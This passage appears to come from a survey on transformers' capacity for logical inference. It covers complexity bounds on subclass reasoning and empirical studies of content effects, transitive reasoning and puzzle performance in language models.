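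An ontology that contains only atomic subclass axioms (statements X ⊑ Y in which X and Y are class names) can be represented as a directed graph, with a node for each class and an arrow from X to Y for each axiom. The axioms entail A ⊑ Z exactly when a path of arrows leads from A to Z.

If there is a path from A to Z, transitivity gives A ⊑ Z. If there isn't, we can construct a world where all the axioms are true and A ⊑ Z is false. This world has a single object, which is only in A and the classes reachable from A. Any axiom X ⊑ Y is true there, because if the object is in X, then X is reachable from A, so Y is too, and the object is also in Y. But the object is in A and not in Z, so the axioms don't entail A ⊑ Z.

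You can also read the arrows of any directed graph as subclass axioms, so subclass reasoning is exactly as hard as path-finding. Axioms like "no fep is a blick" add little difficulty. To check whether they rule out a wug being a blick, you can collect every class reachable from Wug or Blick and look for an axiom that rules out shared members between two of them.

### A scale of difficulty

Five complexity classes matter here, and each contains the ones listed before it:

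- **TC0**: problems that a circuit can solve in a fixed number of parallel rounds, however long the input is. The number of units may grow polynomially with the input, and each unit can take a majority vote over its inputs.
- **L**: problems for an ordinary step-by-step program whose memory grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. It can remember a few places in the input but can't copy the input out.
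- **NL**: the same, except that the program may guess. The answer is yes if some series of guesses leads to yes.
- **P**: problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, such as n² or n³ steps for an input of length n.
- **ExpTime**: problems that may take exponential time, 2 to the power of some polynomial in n.

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class translates into it cheaply.

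Path-finding is in NL because a program only has to store the current class, guess the next arrow, and stop after as many steps as there are classes. Van Melkebeek and Prakriya (2017) note in *Derandomizing Isolation in Space-Bounded Settings* that it is also NL-complete. If every class has at most one listed superclass, there is nothing to guess, and the problem is L-complete instead.

The description logic EL adds "and" and "has some". It can state that everything that is both a dax and a zorp is a mip (Dax ⊓ Zorp ⊑ Mip), or that every wug has some part that is a snell (Wug ⊑ ∃hasPart.Snell). To apply the first axiom to wugs, a reasoner needs both Wug ⊑ Dax and Wug ⊑ Zorp, so it must store a set of results, not just its current place on a path. This makes the problem P-complete. It is in P because an algorithm can keep adding derived statements of a few simple shapes until it finds no new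 ones, and only polynomially many such statements exist. It is as hard as anything in P because EL can express Horn clauses, rules of the form "if p and q, then r", and deciding whether a set of Horn clauses is consistent is P-complete.

ALC adds "not", "or" and "only". If every wug is a dax or a zorp, a reasoner may have to work through both cases, and the cases multiply as it follows relations from one object to the next. With general axioms, which allow any expression on either side of ⊑, subclass reasoning in ALC is ExpTime-complete.

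### Answering at once

A transformer that answers without writing any steps can solve only problems in TC0. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) starts from this result, which comes from earlier work. The result assumes that the number of layers is fixed and that the network stores each value using a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. Each layer then consists of sums, products and comparisons, which a threshold circuit can carry out in a fixed number of rounds, so a fixed number of layers also takes a fixed number of rounds. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) finds that essentially all known results on transformers without a chain of thought place them inside TC0.

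So no such transformer can decide every subclass question unless TC0 = NL. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that a fixed-depth network stays in TC0, and so has the same limit, even if its width, or the number of blank tokens it can use as workspace, grows polynomially with the input.

Nobody has proved that TC0 differs from NL, or even from P. AI systems settled many old questions in complexity theory in the autumn of 2026, but not these. OpenAI's October release contains 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's index of the release, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), lists a proof that random choices add no power to a program with logarithmic memory, but no title there describes a proof that any two of TC0, L, NL and P differ. In November, Hoza (2026), in *NL = UL*, proved that any NL problem has a guessing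 program in which at most one series of guesses succeeds. This is a new fact about path-finding, but it shows that two classes are equal and doesn't separate NL from any smaller class.

Anthropic's proof that VP ≠ VNP, also from November, separates two classes, but they are classes of polynomials, compared by how many additions and multiplications they need. According to Fortnow's post on the blog Computational Complexity, the proof supplies no technique for separating the traditional classes. P versus NP is also open, but none of the results in this section depend on it.

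Most researchers expect TC0 and NL to be different. The expectation is reasonable, but many of them also believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes its refutation.

### Writing out the steps

Merrill and Sabharwal's 2023 theorem compares a transformer with a Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a fixed table of rules. Let t be the number of tokens the transformer writes before it answers.

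1. Anything a Turing machine can do in t steps, some transformer can do by writing about t tokens.
2. Anything a transformer can do by writing t tokens, a Turing machine can do in roughly t² + n² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors.

If t is polynomial in n, so is t² + n². Transformers that write polynomially many tokens can therefore solve exactly the problems in P. This equality doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture. Since P contains NL, a transformer with the right weights can decide every atomic subclass question by writing out a derivation. It can also decide every question in EL. For path-finding, a number of tokens that grows with the square of the input's length is enough.

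To prove the first part, Merrill and Sabharwal have each written token record one move of the machine. To choose the next move, the network has to know what is on the square of tape that the machine is now reading. It adds up the recorded movements to find which square that is, and then uses attention to look up the last time the machine wrote there. For this, attention has to pick out an exact match between two numbers. They represent a number x by the vector

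φ(x) = (x, 1, −x, −1) / √(2(x² + 1))

The product φ(q) · φ(k) equals 1 when q = k and is smaller otherwise. For q = 3 and k = 4, it is about 0.997. For q = 100 and k = 101, it is only about five billionths less than 1. The proof therefore needs precision that grows with the length of the text, while real models work at a fixed precision.

The construction makes three other assumptions. Attention divides its weight equally among the best-matching tokens and gives the others none, while real attention gives every token some weight. A token can attend to earlier tokens but not to itself. A layer can rescale a chosen part of a vector, whereas standard designs rescale the whole vector. The second part of the theorem does not depend on these assumptions.

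What a transformer can compute depends heavily on how many tokens it writes before answering. In 2025, Merrill and Sabharwal showed that if this number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the transformer is still confined to TC0. Writing a brief remark before answering a very long problem therefore does not get it past the limit that applies when it answers immediately.

The network in the theorem's proof processes discrete marks by their shape, according to a fixed table of rules, which comes close to Harnad's strict definition of a symbol system. So nothing in the design of a transformer prevents it from manipulating symbols. The theorem doesn't settle Pavlick's question of whether training on text produces such a network.

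### Eight links in three rounds

A network can also get through a long chain without writing anything, if it has enough layers. Take a chain of eight links, K0 ⊑ K1, K1 ⊑ K2 and so on up to K7 ⊑ K8, and ask whether K0 ⊑ K8. Following one link at a time takes eight steps. Combining every pair of adjoining results at once doubles the known span in each round, so three rounds are enough:

| Round | Longest span known | Results that lead to the answer |
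| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1 link | K0 ⊑ K1, K1 ⊑ K2, …, K7 ⊑ K8 |
| 1 | 2 links | K0 ⊑ K2, K2 ⊑ K4, K4 ⊑ K6, K6 ⊑ K8 |
| 2 | 4 links | K0 ⊑ K4, K4 ⊑ K8 |
| 3 | 8 links | K0 ⊑ K8 |

A chain of a thousand links takes only ten rounds. The price is a lot of extra work. The network can't tell in advance which results it will need, so in every round it checks, for every pair of classes i and j, whether some class k lies between them:

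Bᵣ₊₁(i, j) is true if, for some k, Bᵣ(i, k) and Bᵣ(k, j) are both true.

Bᵣ(i, j) means that a path of at most 2ʳ links leads from i to j. With nine classes, each round requires checking 9³ = 729 combinations, while following the chain link by link takes eight lookups in total.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) construct a transformer that finds paths in any directed graph. It has 17 opening layers, a two-layer block repeated ⌈log₂ n⌉ times for n classes, and one final layer. Depth that grows with the logarithm of the number of classes is therefore enough for atomic subclass reasoning. This result is also proved unconditionally, and only the claim that fixed depth is not enough assumes TC0 ≠ NL. The construction has demanding requirements, though. The input must be a complete table of which classes have arrows between them, followed by n³ blank tokens for workspace. Some attention units must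 look ahead in the text, which those in ordinary chat models can't do. The proof also uses the same idealized attention as before.

An ordinary transformer with d layers can run the same procedure on any graph of n classes if 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ ≤ d. Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that 32 layers can handle 128 classes and 80 layers can handle 2.1 billion, which they call practically unbounded. Depth is therefore not a practical limit, but workspace is, because the construction needs about two million blank tokens for 128 classes and about 10²⁸ for 2.1 billion.

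They also trained networks to test whether depth requirements in practice match the theory, using a different task: tracking a series of rearrangements of five objects. They measured the longest series on which a network was still at least 95% accurate, taking the best of several training runs. Each doubling of that length took about 4.8 more layers, close to the 4 that their most economical construction needs. On their fitted line, going from 6 layers to 24 extends the length from about 23 rearrangements to about 310. Making a 6-layer network eight times wider, from 128 to 1,024, extends it only from about 9 to 30. For this task, training found solutions that use depth about as efficiently as the theory allows. The experiment didn't include subclass graphs.

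Extra depth helps less with richer logics. Even a transformer whose depth grows as a power of the logarithm of the input length cannot solve P-complete problems, and so cannot decide every question in EL, unless NC = P. NC is the class of problems that parallel computers can solve in a number of rounds that grows at the same rate.

| Reasoning problem | Immediate answer, fixed depth | Immediate answer, logarithmic depth | Polynomially many written tokens |
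| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atomic subclass chains | No, unless TC0 = NL | Yes | Yes |
| EL | No, unless TC0 = P | No, unless NC = P | Yes |
| ALC with general axioms | No | No | No |

The result in the last row doesn't depend on an unproven conjecture. The time hierarchy theorem, a result from the 1960s, implies that some problems in ExpTime are not in P, so no ExpTime-complete problem is in P. Therefore no single transformer can decide every ALC question with a derivation of polynomial length, and no conventional program can do so in polynomial time.

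### Short chains and learned procedures

If TC0 ≠ NL, a model that answers without writing out intermediate steps cannot do general deduction over chains of unlimited length, however well it scores. It may be doing deduction up to some length, or using a shortcut. For example, if the premises form a single unbranched chain and the prompt lists them in order, A ⊑ Z holds whenever A comes before Z, so a model can answer every question correctly without combining premises. A good test therefore shuffles the premises and adds dead-end branches.

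The TC0 limit applies to the worst case over inputs of unlimited length, so it doesn't rule out solving short ones. For any fixed maximum length there are finitely many possible questions, and a large enough network can represent all the answers. If a model with 80 layers fails on a chain of eight links, the TC0 limit does not explain the failure.

The theorems show that there are weights with which a model would carry out a procedure, but not that training will find those weights. Writing out steps doesn't guarantee that a model will learn the procedure either. Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) found in *Boule or Baguette?* that on problems that needed long proofs but varied little, models trained to write proofs did worse than models trained to answer directly.

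The doubling procedure also complicates the prediction about the wug problem that treats a sharp drop in accuracy on long chains as a sign of surface form. A network that applies transitivity perfectly for a fixed number of rounds would show the same drop, since three rounds can cover eight links but not nine. The chain length at which accuracy drops is better evidence. If that length changes when researchers add layers but keep the training data the same, depth is the likely cause. If it changes with the longest chains in the training data while depth stays the same, the model has probably learned something narrower than the rule.

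## Tests of logical inference when the content changes

Proofs about what transformers can compute do not establish which procedures a trained model has learned. One way to find out is to test for content effects by changing the words of an argument but not its logical form. Psychologists developed this method to study people, so researchers can also use it to compare people and models directly.

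### One argument in three versions

Take this argument form:

All F are W. All R are W. So all R are F.

In ontology notation, the argument has the premises F ⊑ W and R ⊑ W and the conclusion R ⊑ F. It is invalid because, if the only object in the world is in R and W but not in F, both premises are true and the conclusion is false. The form is tempting because it is close to a valid one. Misreading "all F are W" as "all W are F" gives R ⊑ W ⊑ F, and the conclusion then follows by transitivity.

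| Version | Premises | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Believable | All flowers need water. All roses need water. | All roses are flowers. |
| Unbelievable | All insects need oxygen. All mice need oxygen. | All mice are insects. |
| Invented words | All trenks need vosh. All plimmers need vosh. | All plimmers are trenks. |

The first two rows follow examples in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025). The correct answer is "invalid" in every row. A model that judges by plausibility wrongly accepts the argument about roses. It correctly rejects the one about mice, but only because mice aren't insects. It can't judge the one about plimmers by plausibility, because "plimmers" is a made-up word.

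So among invalid arguments, the revealing ones have true conclusions. Among valid arguments, they have false conclusions, as in "all mammals walk, whales are mammals, so whales walk". A good test includes all four combinations. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, compute the content effect from the accuracy A in each group:

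CE = ½ [A(valid, believable) − A(valid, unbelievable) + A(invalid, unbelievable) − A(invalid, believable)]

The result is 0 when believability makes no difference and 1 when it determines every answer. A model that answers "invalid" to everything also gets 0, so the result means little without the overall accuracy.

### People and models make similar mistakes

A syllogism is an argument that draws a conclusion about two terms from two premises, each linking one of those terms to a third. In a 1983 experiment by Jonathan Evans and colleagues, people accepted invalid syllogisms with believable conclusions about 90% of the time.

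Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, looked for the same pattern in language models. For the study's final version, they gave three kinds of problem to nearly a thousand people and five models, including GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2. They wrote new problems in case the classic ones were in the training data.

In the easiest problems, people and models had to work out what follows from a comparison, such as "puddles are bigger than seas". Both mostly gave the logical answer, that seas are smaller than puddles, and content had no detectable effect on accuracy. Syllogisms were harder, and both did better on them when the logical answer was also believable. Their main mistake was accepting an invalid argument because its conclusion was believable.

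The hardest problem was the Wason selection task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the task is to choose which cards to turn over to check the rule that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The correct choice is D and 7, but most people choose D and 3. The task becomes much easier when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21 and the cards show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16". Realistic rules also helped the models, which were generally more accurate than the people.

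Lampinen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which academic mathematicians solved the abstract version less than half the time. Since mathematicians surely have the rule for "if", a content effect is weak evidence that a language model lacks it.

The results with invented words are stronger evidence that some models rely on surface form. When invented words replaced familiar ones, GPT-3.5 and Chinchilla, a 2022 model from DeepMind, tended to call syllogisms valid whether or not they were. The PaLM 2 models did respond to the logical form. However, the bias towards answering "valid" depended partly on how the researchers derived answers from the models' probabilities.

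Lampinen and colleagues suggest that content effects may arise because models copy the mistakes in human writing, or because relying on plausibility helps them predict text that is mostly about believable things. Bertolazzi and colleagues conjecture that, because most valid arguments in print also have true premises, a model rarely sees a valid argument for a false conclusion and may never learn to separate validity from truth.

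### Familiar conclusions and unfamiliar symbols

A model can also misjudge an inference because it remembers a particular fact. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, asked three models whether one sentence entails another. They replaced the relation in the first sentence with a random one. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" supports the conclusion that he is a politician from Texas, but "George Bush resided in Texas" does not. They separately asked each model whether the conclusion was true.

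The models accepted unsupported conclusions about twice as often when they also labeled those conclusions true: 1.9 times as often for LLaMA-65B, 2.2 times for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 times for PaLM-540B.

The prompts offered "entailment" as one of three options and included four worked examples with explanations, and telling the models to ignore what they knew changed little. This weakens the objection that the models were just being helpful, as a person might be in answering "yes" when told that Bush lived in Texas and asked whether he is a politician from there. About 10% of the random premises supported the conclusion by accident, too few to explain the doubling unless they were concentrated among the familiar conclusions.

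In another experiment, McKenna and colleagues kept the relations and changed the names. "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice", and the inference remains valid when India and rice are replaced with Helsinki and apples. GPT-3.5 recognized 92.3% of the valid inferences with the original names, 66.5% with names that are rare in news text, and 55.3% with common ones. Common names lowered the score more than rare ones, which suggests that the drop wasn't just due to unusual names breaking into odd tokens. The models seem to have used the names to recall memorized facts.

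Tang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are In-Context Semantic Reasoners rather than Symbolic Reasoners*, removed the meaning of the relations instead. They gave models facts about a family tree and rules, such as that a mother's sister is an aunt, and asked whether further statements were true. In another version, they replaced words such as "parent" with arbitrary labels such as "r1". With worked examples and a chain of thought, GPT-4 scored 91.1% with the ordinary words and 67.6% with the labels, where guessing gives about 50%. A conventional logic program scored 100%.

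A further comparison complicates this apparently strong evidence for the surface-form hypothesis. When Tang and colleagues deleted the rules and kept the ordinary words, GPT-4 scored 90.4%, against 90.0% with the rules. GPT-4 had already learned what an aunt is, so the version with ordinary words didn't test whether it could apply a rule from the prompt, and the high score on that version can't serve as a baseline for that ability.

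Another version of the test shuffled the family words, so that "mother" might be called "sister" throughout. If GPT-4 had relied only on familiar associations, it should have done worst on this version, because those associations were misleading. It scored 73.4%, better than with the arbitrary labels, so some of its difficulty with the labels must have had another cause, perhaps the unfamiliar notation. ChatGPT's scores fit the surface-form hypothesis better, at 48.9% on the shuffled words and 53.7% on the labels, though both are close to guessing.

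Using words instead of codes helped ChatGPT only when the words supplied useful knowledge. A second dataset used statements unrelated to common sense, such as "the bear likes the dog". When ChatGPT answered without examples or a chain of thought, replacing the nouns in these statements with codes made almost no difference. On the simplest problems, it scored 69.0% with words and 69.1% with codes.

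### Changed names, numbers and clauses

Some changes of wording should make no difference to anyone. Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *A Peek into Token Bias*, tested such changes using matched pairs of problems. Let n₁₂ be the number of pairs in which a model solves the original and fails the altered version, and n₂₁ the number in which the reverse happens. If its errors are just random slips, the two numbers should be about equal. The test statistic is

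z = (n₂₁ − n₁₂) / √(n₂₁ + n₁₂)

For instance, 60 losses and 30 gains give z ≈ −3.2, which would happen by chance less than once in 500 trials.

One experiment used a famous problem about Linda, a former activist. People tend to rate "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "Linda is a bank teller", although two things can't be more probable together than either is alone. Jiang and colleagues put this problem in the prompt as a worked example and then asked new problems about other people. Every model they tested did worse on the new problems when "Linda" was changed to "Bob" in the example.

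They also took an invalid syllogism about roses and flowers and replaced "all" and "some" with equivalent phrases, such as "a subset of". Most models did worse, though Llama 3 70B did not. This is better evidence for the surface-form hypothesis than a drop after a change of topic, because "all" and "some" carry the logical form, and a model that can apply a rule only in its textbook wording has not learned the general rule.

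The test Jiang and colleagues used can't establish their conclusion that the models weren't genuine reasoners. It detects whether wording has any consistent effect, and with enough problems even a tiny effect becomes statistically significant. People would fail it too, because one criterion was that a genuine reasoner shouldn't benefit from hints, and most students do.

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test with arithmetic in *GSM-Symbolic*. They turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school math problems, into templates with blanks for names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 sets of 100 questions, and tested 25 models. Changing the names had a small effect on accuracy, and changing the numbers had a larger one.

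GSM-Symbolic treats the variation in a model's scores across 50 sets of 100 questions as a sign of fragile reasoning. Gemma 2 9B, for example, scored over 12 points higher on its best set than on its worst. But random slips alone could produce a gap that large. If a model has an 80% chance of solving any given question, its scores on sets of 100 have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 sets will typically differ by about 18 points.

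For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was at the high end of the scores on the rewritten sets. Random errors would not favor the originals so consistently, and Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that some of the original questions had leaked into the training data. GPT-4o, however, scored only negligibly lower on the rewritten sets.

The largest effect came from adding a clause that seems relevant but isn't. Suppose Ana picks 40 apples on Friday and 30 on Saturday, and five of Saturday's apples are small. She still has 70 apples, but a model trained mostly on problems in which every number matters may subtract five. Such clauses reduced accuracy by up to 65%, and giving the models worked examples with similar clauses did not fix this.

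The surface-form hypothesis predicts this mistake, but the mistake may come from interpreting the problem rather than from calculating. Whether small apples count is open to interpretation, and school problems train readers to use every number. Adding a premise about an unrelated class in an ontology would be a cleaner test, because the meaning of ⊑ leaves nothing to interpret.

### What reasoning models score

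These experiments all used models from 2024 or earlier. In December 2025, Poddar and colleagues published results for 14 newer models on 160 syllogisms. They started with 40 syllogisms and made three more versions of each: one with invented words, one with the premises swapped, and one with both changes.

| Model | Accuracy | Same answer after a change to invented words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 99.2% |
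| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.5% | 97.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 95.8% | 92.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.8% | 81.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.2% | 92.1% |

Six of the models scored above 95%. The top two models in the table write out their reasoning before answering, and GPT-OSS-20B beat the much larger Llama 3.3 70B by 30 points, so training mattered more than size. Consistency alone is weak evidence of logical inference. Llama 3.2 3B gave the same answer to both items in most pairs because it rejected nearly everything, including 84% of the valid arguments.

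Poddar and colleagues report that belief bias, the gap in accuracy between arguments where logic and belief agree and arguments where they conflict, ranged from under 2 points in the best models to 46.9 points in Llama 3.2 3B. The Llama figure is misleading because they count conclusions with invented words as unbelievable, which leaves 64 invalid arguments but only 18 valid ones in the group where logic and belief are supposed to agree. A model that rejected every argument would get 78% of that group right and 26% of the other group, an apparent bias of 52 points. The low figures for the best models aren't affected, because those models got almost everything right in both groups.

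Bertolazzi and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring the effect separately for valid and invalid arguments. They built 1,280 syllogisms that cover all 64 types of premise pair, using familiar classes such as labradors, dogs and canines. They tested ten open models with 4 to 32 billion weights, first with an immediate answer and then with a chain of thought. For Qwen2.5-32B the accuracies were:

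| Argument | Immediate answer | Chain of thought |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Valid, believable | 100.0% | 98.7% |
| Valid, unbelievable | 60.9% | 93.1% |
| Invalid, believable | 67.5% | 86.7% |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 98.0% | 100.0% |

For immediate answers, believability made a difference of 39.1 points on valid arguments and 30.5 on invalid ones, which gives a content effect of about 0.35. Writing out the steps (chain of thought) reduced it to about 0.10. For Qwen3-14B, a newer model, it fell from 0.21 to below 0.02, while for Qwen3-32B it started at 0.06 and stayed there. Every model scored above 89% with a chain of thought.

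This is the best evidence that a model can have a rule and still show a content effect. The weights are the same in both columns, so the model already had whatever it uses to reject a believable but invalid argument, but often failed to use it when answering immediately. *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (Russin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) explains content effects in people and models as competition between stored knowledge and step-by-step reasoning, which fits this result.

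Near-perfect scores on short syllogisms don't extend to every subject. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* cites a 2025 study in which models given no worked examples scored between 23% and 70% on biomedical syllogisms. Technical vocabulary and more complicated sentences could both have lowered the scores, so the study doesn't test the use of logical rules in isolation.

### Long puzzles and output limits

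In June 2025 an Apple team that included Mirzadeh published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini did well on small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero, and giving them the algorithm didn't help. Near that size they also wrote less reasoning, though they had room for more.

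Alex Lawsen replied within days that the experiment failed to separate reasoning from writing out a long answer. A tower of n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and the models had to list them all. At about ten tokens a move, 13 disks need some 82,000 tokens, but the models could write only about 64,000. Lawsen also noticed that the river-crossing puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, yet the researchers had marked models wrong for failing to solve it. When Lawsen asked instead for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one.

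The objection that some puzzles were unsolvable is decisive for those puzzles. The output limit explains less, because the models already failed at around ten disks, where the 1,023 moves fit easily within the limit. Later in 2025, Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues confirmed this in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. The models still failed at around eight disks when asked for only a few moves at a time. However, they solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed.

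A model can know the rule and still fail at ten disks, because small slips add up, as they do on long subclass chains. Even at 99.9% accuracy per move, a system would complete all 1,023 moves only about 36% of the time. A model that can write the program but can't carry out a thousand steps itself knows the procedure in the same sense that most programmers do. But slips would not explain why the models wrote less as the puzzles got harder.

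### Separating rules from familiar patterns

High scores need as much scrutiny as low ones. Syllogisms have only 64 types of premise pair, 27 of which yield a valid conclusion, and logic textbooks have listed the valid forms for centuries. A model could memorize the list and match each new problem against it, and changing the nouns wouldn't reveal this. Similarly, GSM-Symbolic's 100 templates have been public since 2024, and a model trained on thousands of problems generated from them may handle any name or number but only those 100 kinds of problem.

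The most useful control is to remove the premises. Tang and colleagues deleted the rules, and McKenna and colleagues similarly used random premises. If a model's answers stay the same, they came from stored knowledge, whatever the score. This control is easy to run and works even when nobody knows what was in the training data.

It helps to test a model with both invented words and false statements in familiar words, because success on both is hard to explain by word associations. Studies also need to report accuracy on valid and invalid arguments separately. Otherwise, a model's habit of answering "no" can be mistaken for logical ability or content bias.

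None of this rules out a memorized template. Ruling that out requires problems that are new in form as well as in wording. Changing "some" to "a subset of" is a start. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a competition that goes further, presenting some syllogisms in other languages and adding irrelevant premises to some. Saparov and He's software generates whole ontologies of invented classes, so the particular combination of premises is unlikely to have appeared anywhere, though only researchers who control a model's training can be certain that the combination is new to it.

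Griffiths and colleagues call for tests that are unlike the training data and "species-fair", meaning that people and models face comparable conditions. A person who answers within seconds should be compared with a model that answers immediately, and a person who has pencil and paper should be compared with a model that writes a chain of thought. Lampinen and colleagues found that people who took longer over the Wason task were more accurate, so a comparison that ignores time can make either people or models look more logical.

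Even with all these controls, a syllogism tests only one step of inference. A model that looked up each pair of premises in a perfect table of conclusions would pass. If the table accepts any words, it already does part of what a rule does, but the model may still be unable to use one conclusion as a premise for the next. Testing that requires longer chains, like the one from wugs to blicks.

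## Tests of transitive subclass reasoning

A model that classifies sparrows as birds and birds as animals should also classify sparrows as animals. Around 2020, researchers began testing this on BERT, a small Google model from 2018 that learned by filling in blanks in text. They used real classes, so BERT could pass by reproducing memorized answers, and the results depended heavily on how they posed the questions.

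### Early tests on BERT

Given 18 sentences like "A robin is a ___" and nine categories to choose from, BERT picked the correct broader class, or hypernym, every time. *On the Systematicity of Probing Contextualized Word Representations* (Ravichander, Hovy and colleagues, 2020) tested the same sentences in the plural. BERT's first choice for "A car is a ___" was "vehicle", but for "cars are ___" it was "trees".

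On a larger set of 576 words, BERT chose the right category for 67.5% of the words in the singular and 44.1% in the plural. It got both right for only 36.6% of the words, or about 54% of those it got right in the singular. Word2vec, an older method that gives each word a single fixed vector, got both right for 43.8% by choosing the category with the closest vector.

The plural might be harder because "cars are" usually comes before a word like "expensive" or "parked", so BERT's training data had few examples of a category name there. If so, BERT's knowledge that cars are vehicles was tied to a particular kind of sentence, as the surface-form hypothesis predicts. These questions also don't test transitivity, because each involves only a single subclass link.

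Lin and Ng (2022), in *Does BERT Know that the IS-A Relation Is Transitive?*, tested transitivity directly. They took 1,665 triples from WordNet, a database that arranges the meanings of English words by subclass. One example is humanoid ⊑ automaton ⊑ artifact. They never asked BERT a question. Instead, they built a probe from its internal vectors:

1. They gave BERT an example sentence for each word and recorded its vector for that word, a list of 768 numbers.
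2. They represented each pair of words by joining the two vectors end to end.
3. To classify a new pair, they found the closest of 1,998 labeled training pairs and copied its label, "is-a" or "not is-a".

This probe was right 72.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It accepted A ⊑ C in 66.2% of the triples overall, and in 82.4% of those where it had accepted both A ⊑ B and B ⊑ C. Logical consistency would have required 100% in the second case, and Lin and Ng concluded that BERT lacks the ability to make logically consistent predictions. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) cites the same study as a sign that BERT has acquired transitivity to some extent.

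The numbers are weak evidence for either reading. In every true pair, the second class is broader than the first. The false pairs come from two separately chosen branches, so either class may be the broader one. A probe could therefore do fairly well by checking whether the first word looks specific and the second looks general. If it accepts A ⊑ B, A's vector probably looks specific, and if it accepts B ⊑ C, C's vector probably looks general. It is then likely to accept A ⊑ C as well, without reasoning transitively. The shortfall from 100% is also hard to interpret, because with two thousand training pairs scattered through a space of 1,536 dimensions, the nearest one can easily be irrelevant, whatever BERT has learned.

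### A chain of invented classes

Memory is no help with the invented classes of PrOntoQA, the test by Saparov and He. In one problem, nine classes form a chain from jompus at the bottom to numpus at the top, and various properties belong to classes along the way. Alex is a zumpus, and the question is whether Alex is hot. The correct proof climbs the chain

Zumpus ⊑ Tumpus ⊑ Wumpus ⊑ Impus ⊑ Dumpus

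and then uses the premise that no dumpus is hot. Another premise says that every yumpus is hot, so matching the word "hot" isn't enough to find the answer.

InstructGPT reasoned correctly up to dumpus. It then did not use the premise about heat and continued to vumpus and numpus. Numpus is the top class, but InstructGPT next wrote that numpuses are jompuses, which is not among the premises. This returned it to the bottom of the chain. It then moved up to zumpus again, concluded that Alex was feisty, and answered "true".

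InstructGPT made six valid subclass steps in a row using words in ways absent from its training data. It then continued past the point where it should have stopped, and invented a premise when it ran out of real ones. The valid steps are hard to explain if the model was only matching familiar sentences about the world, but a model can also learn from text what a written proof usually looks like. More recent studies look for evidence in how accuracy and effort change with the length of the chain.

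### Comparing ranks and stepping through premises

Most people know at once that windmills are larger than toasters, though they have probably never compared the two. But if they learn that Leo is taller than Max, Max is taller than Owen, and Owen is taller than Zoe, they have to work out that Leo is taller than Zoe. Russin and colleagues argue that both people and neural networks handle these two cases with different strategies, which they call geometric and algebraic.

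In the geometric strategy, a learner gradually builds a rank for each item, like a position on a number line, and answers a question by comparing the ranks of the two items in it. In the algebraic strategy, the learner starts from one of the two items and steps from premise to premise until it reaches the other, without storing any ranks.

Both strategies give transitive answers, but only the algebraic one applies transitivity as a rule. The geometric strategy compares ranks, which are numbers, so if r(A) > r(B) and r(B) > r(C), then r(A) > r(C). Cheng and Lippl (2026), in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, point out that ranks therefore cannot represent a cycle such as rock, paper, scissors. Pigeons, rats and monkeys also make transitive inferences, and they may do so only by comparing ranks. So a correct answer about a pair the learner has never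 seen together does not prove that the learner used logical deduction. Such an answer doesn't reproduce familiar wording either, so the geometric strategy fits neither the symbolic nor the surface-form hypothesis very well.

Russin and colleagues tell the strategies apart by distance. Let d be the number of premises that separate two items, so that d = 1 for neighbors. If a learner compares ranks with a random error of standard deviation σ, then

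P(correct) = Φ(d/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Accuracy rises with distance, because it is easier to tell apart two points on a line when they are far from each other.

Stepping through premises gets harder with distance, because a longer chain takes more steps. Suppose the learner has time for K steps, with K varying at random from question to question, and guesses if it runs out. If the walk takes L steps, then

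P(correct) = ½ + ½ P(L ≤ K)

If the walk starts in the wrong direction, it continues to the end of the line, and the learner infers that the other item is in the opposite direction. On a line of n items, the average walk between items that aren't neighbors therefore takes (n − 1 + d)/4 steps, which still grows with the distance d.

With the settings that Russin and colleagues use (nine items, σ = 3 and a budget of one to five steps), the formulas give:

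| Distance | Comparing ranks | Stepping through premises |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 63% | 100% |
| 2 | 75% | 85% |
| 4 | 91% | 80% |
| 6 | 98% | 75% |

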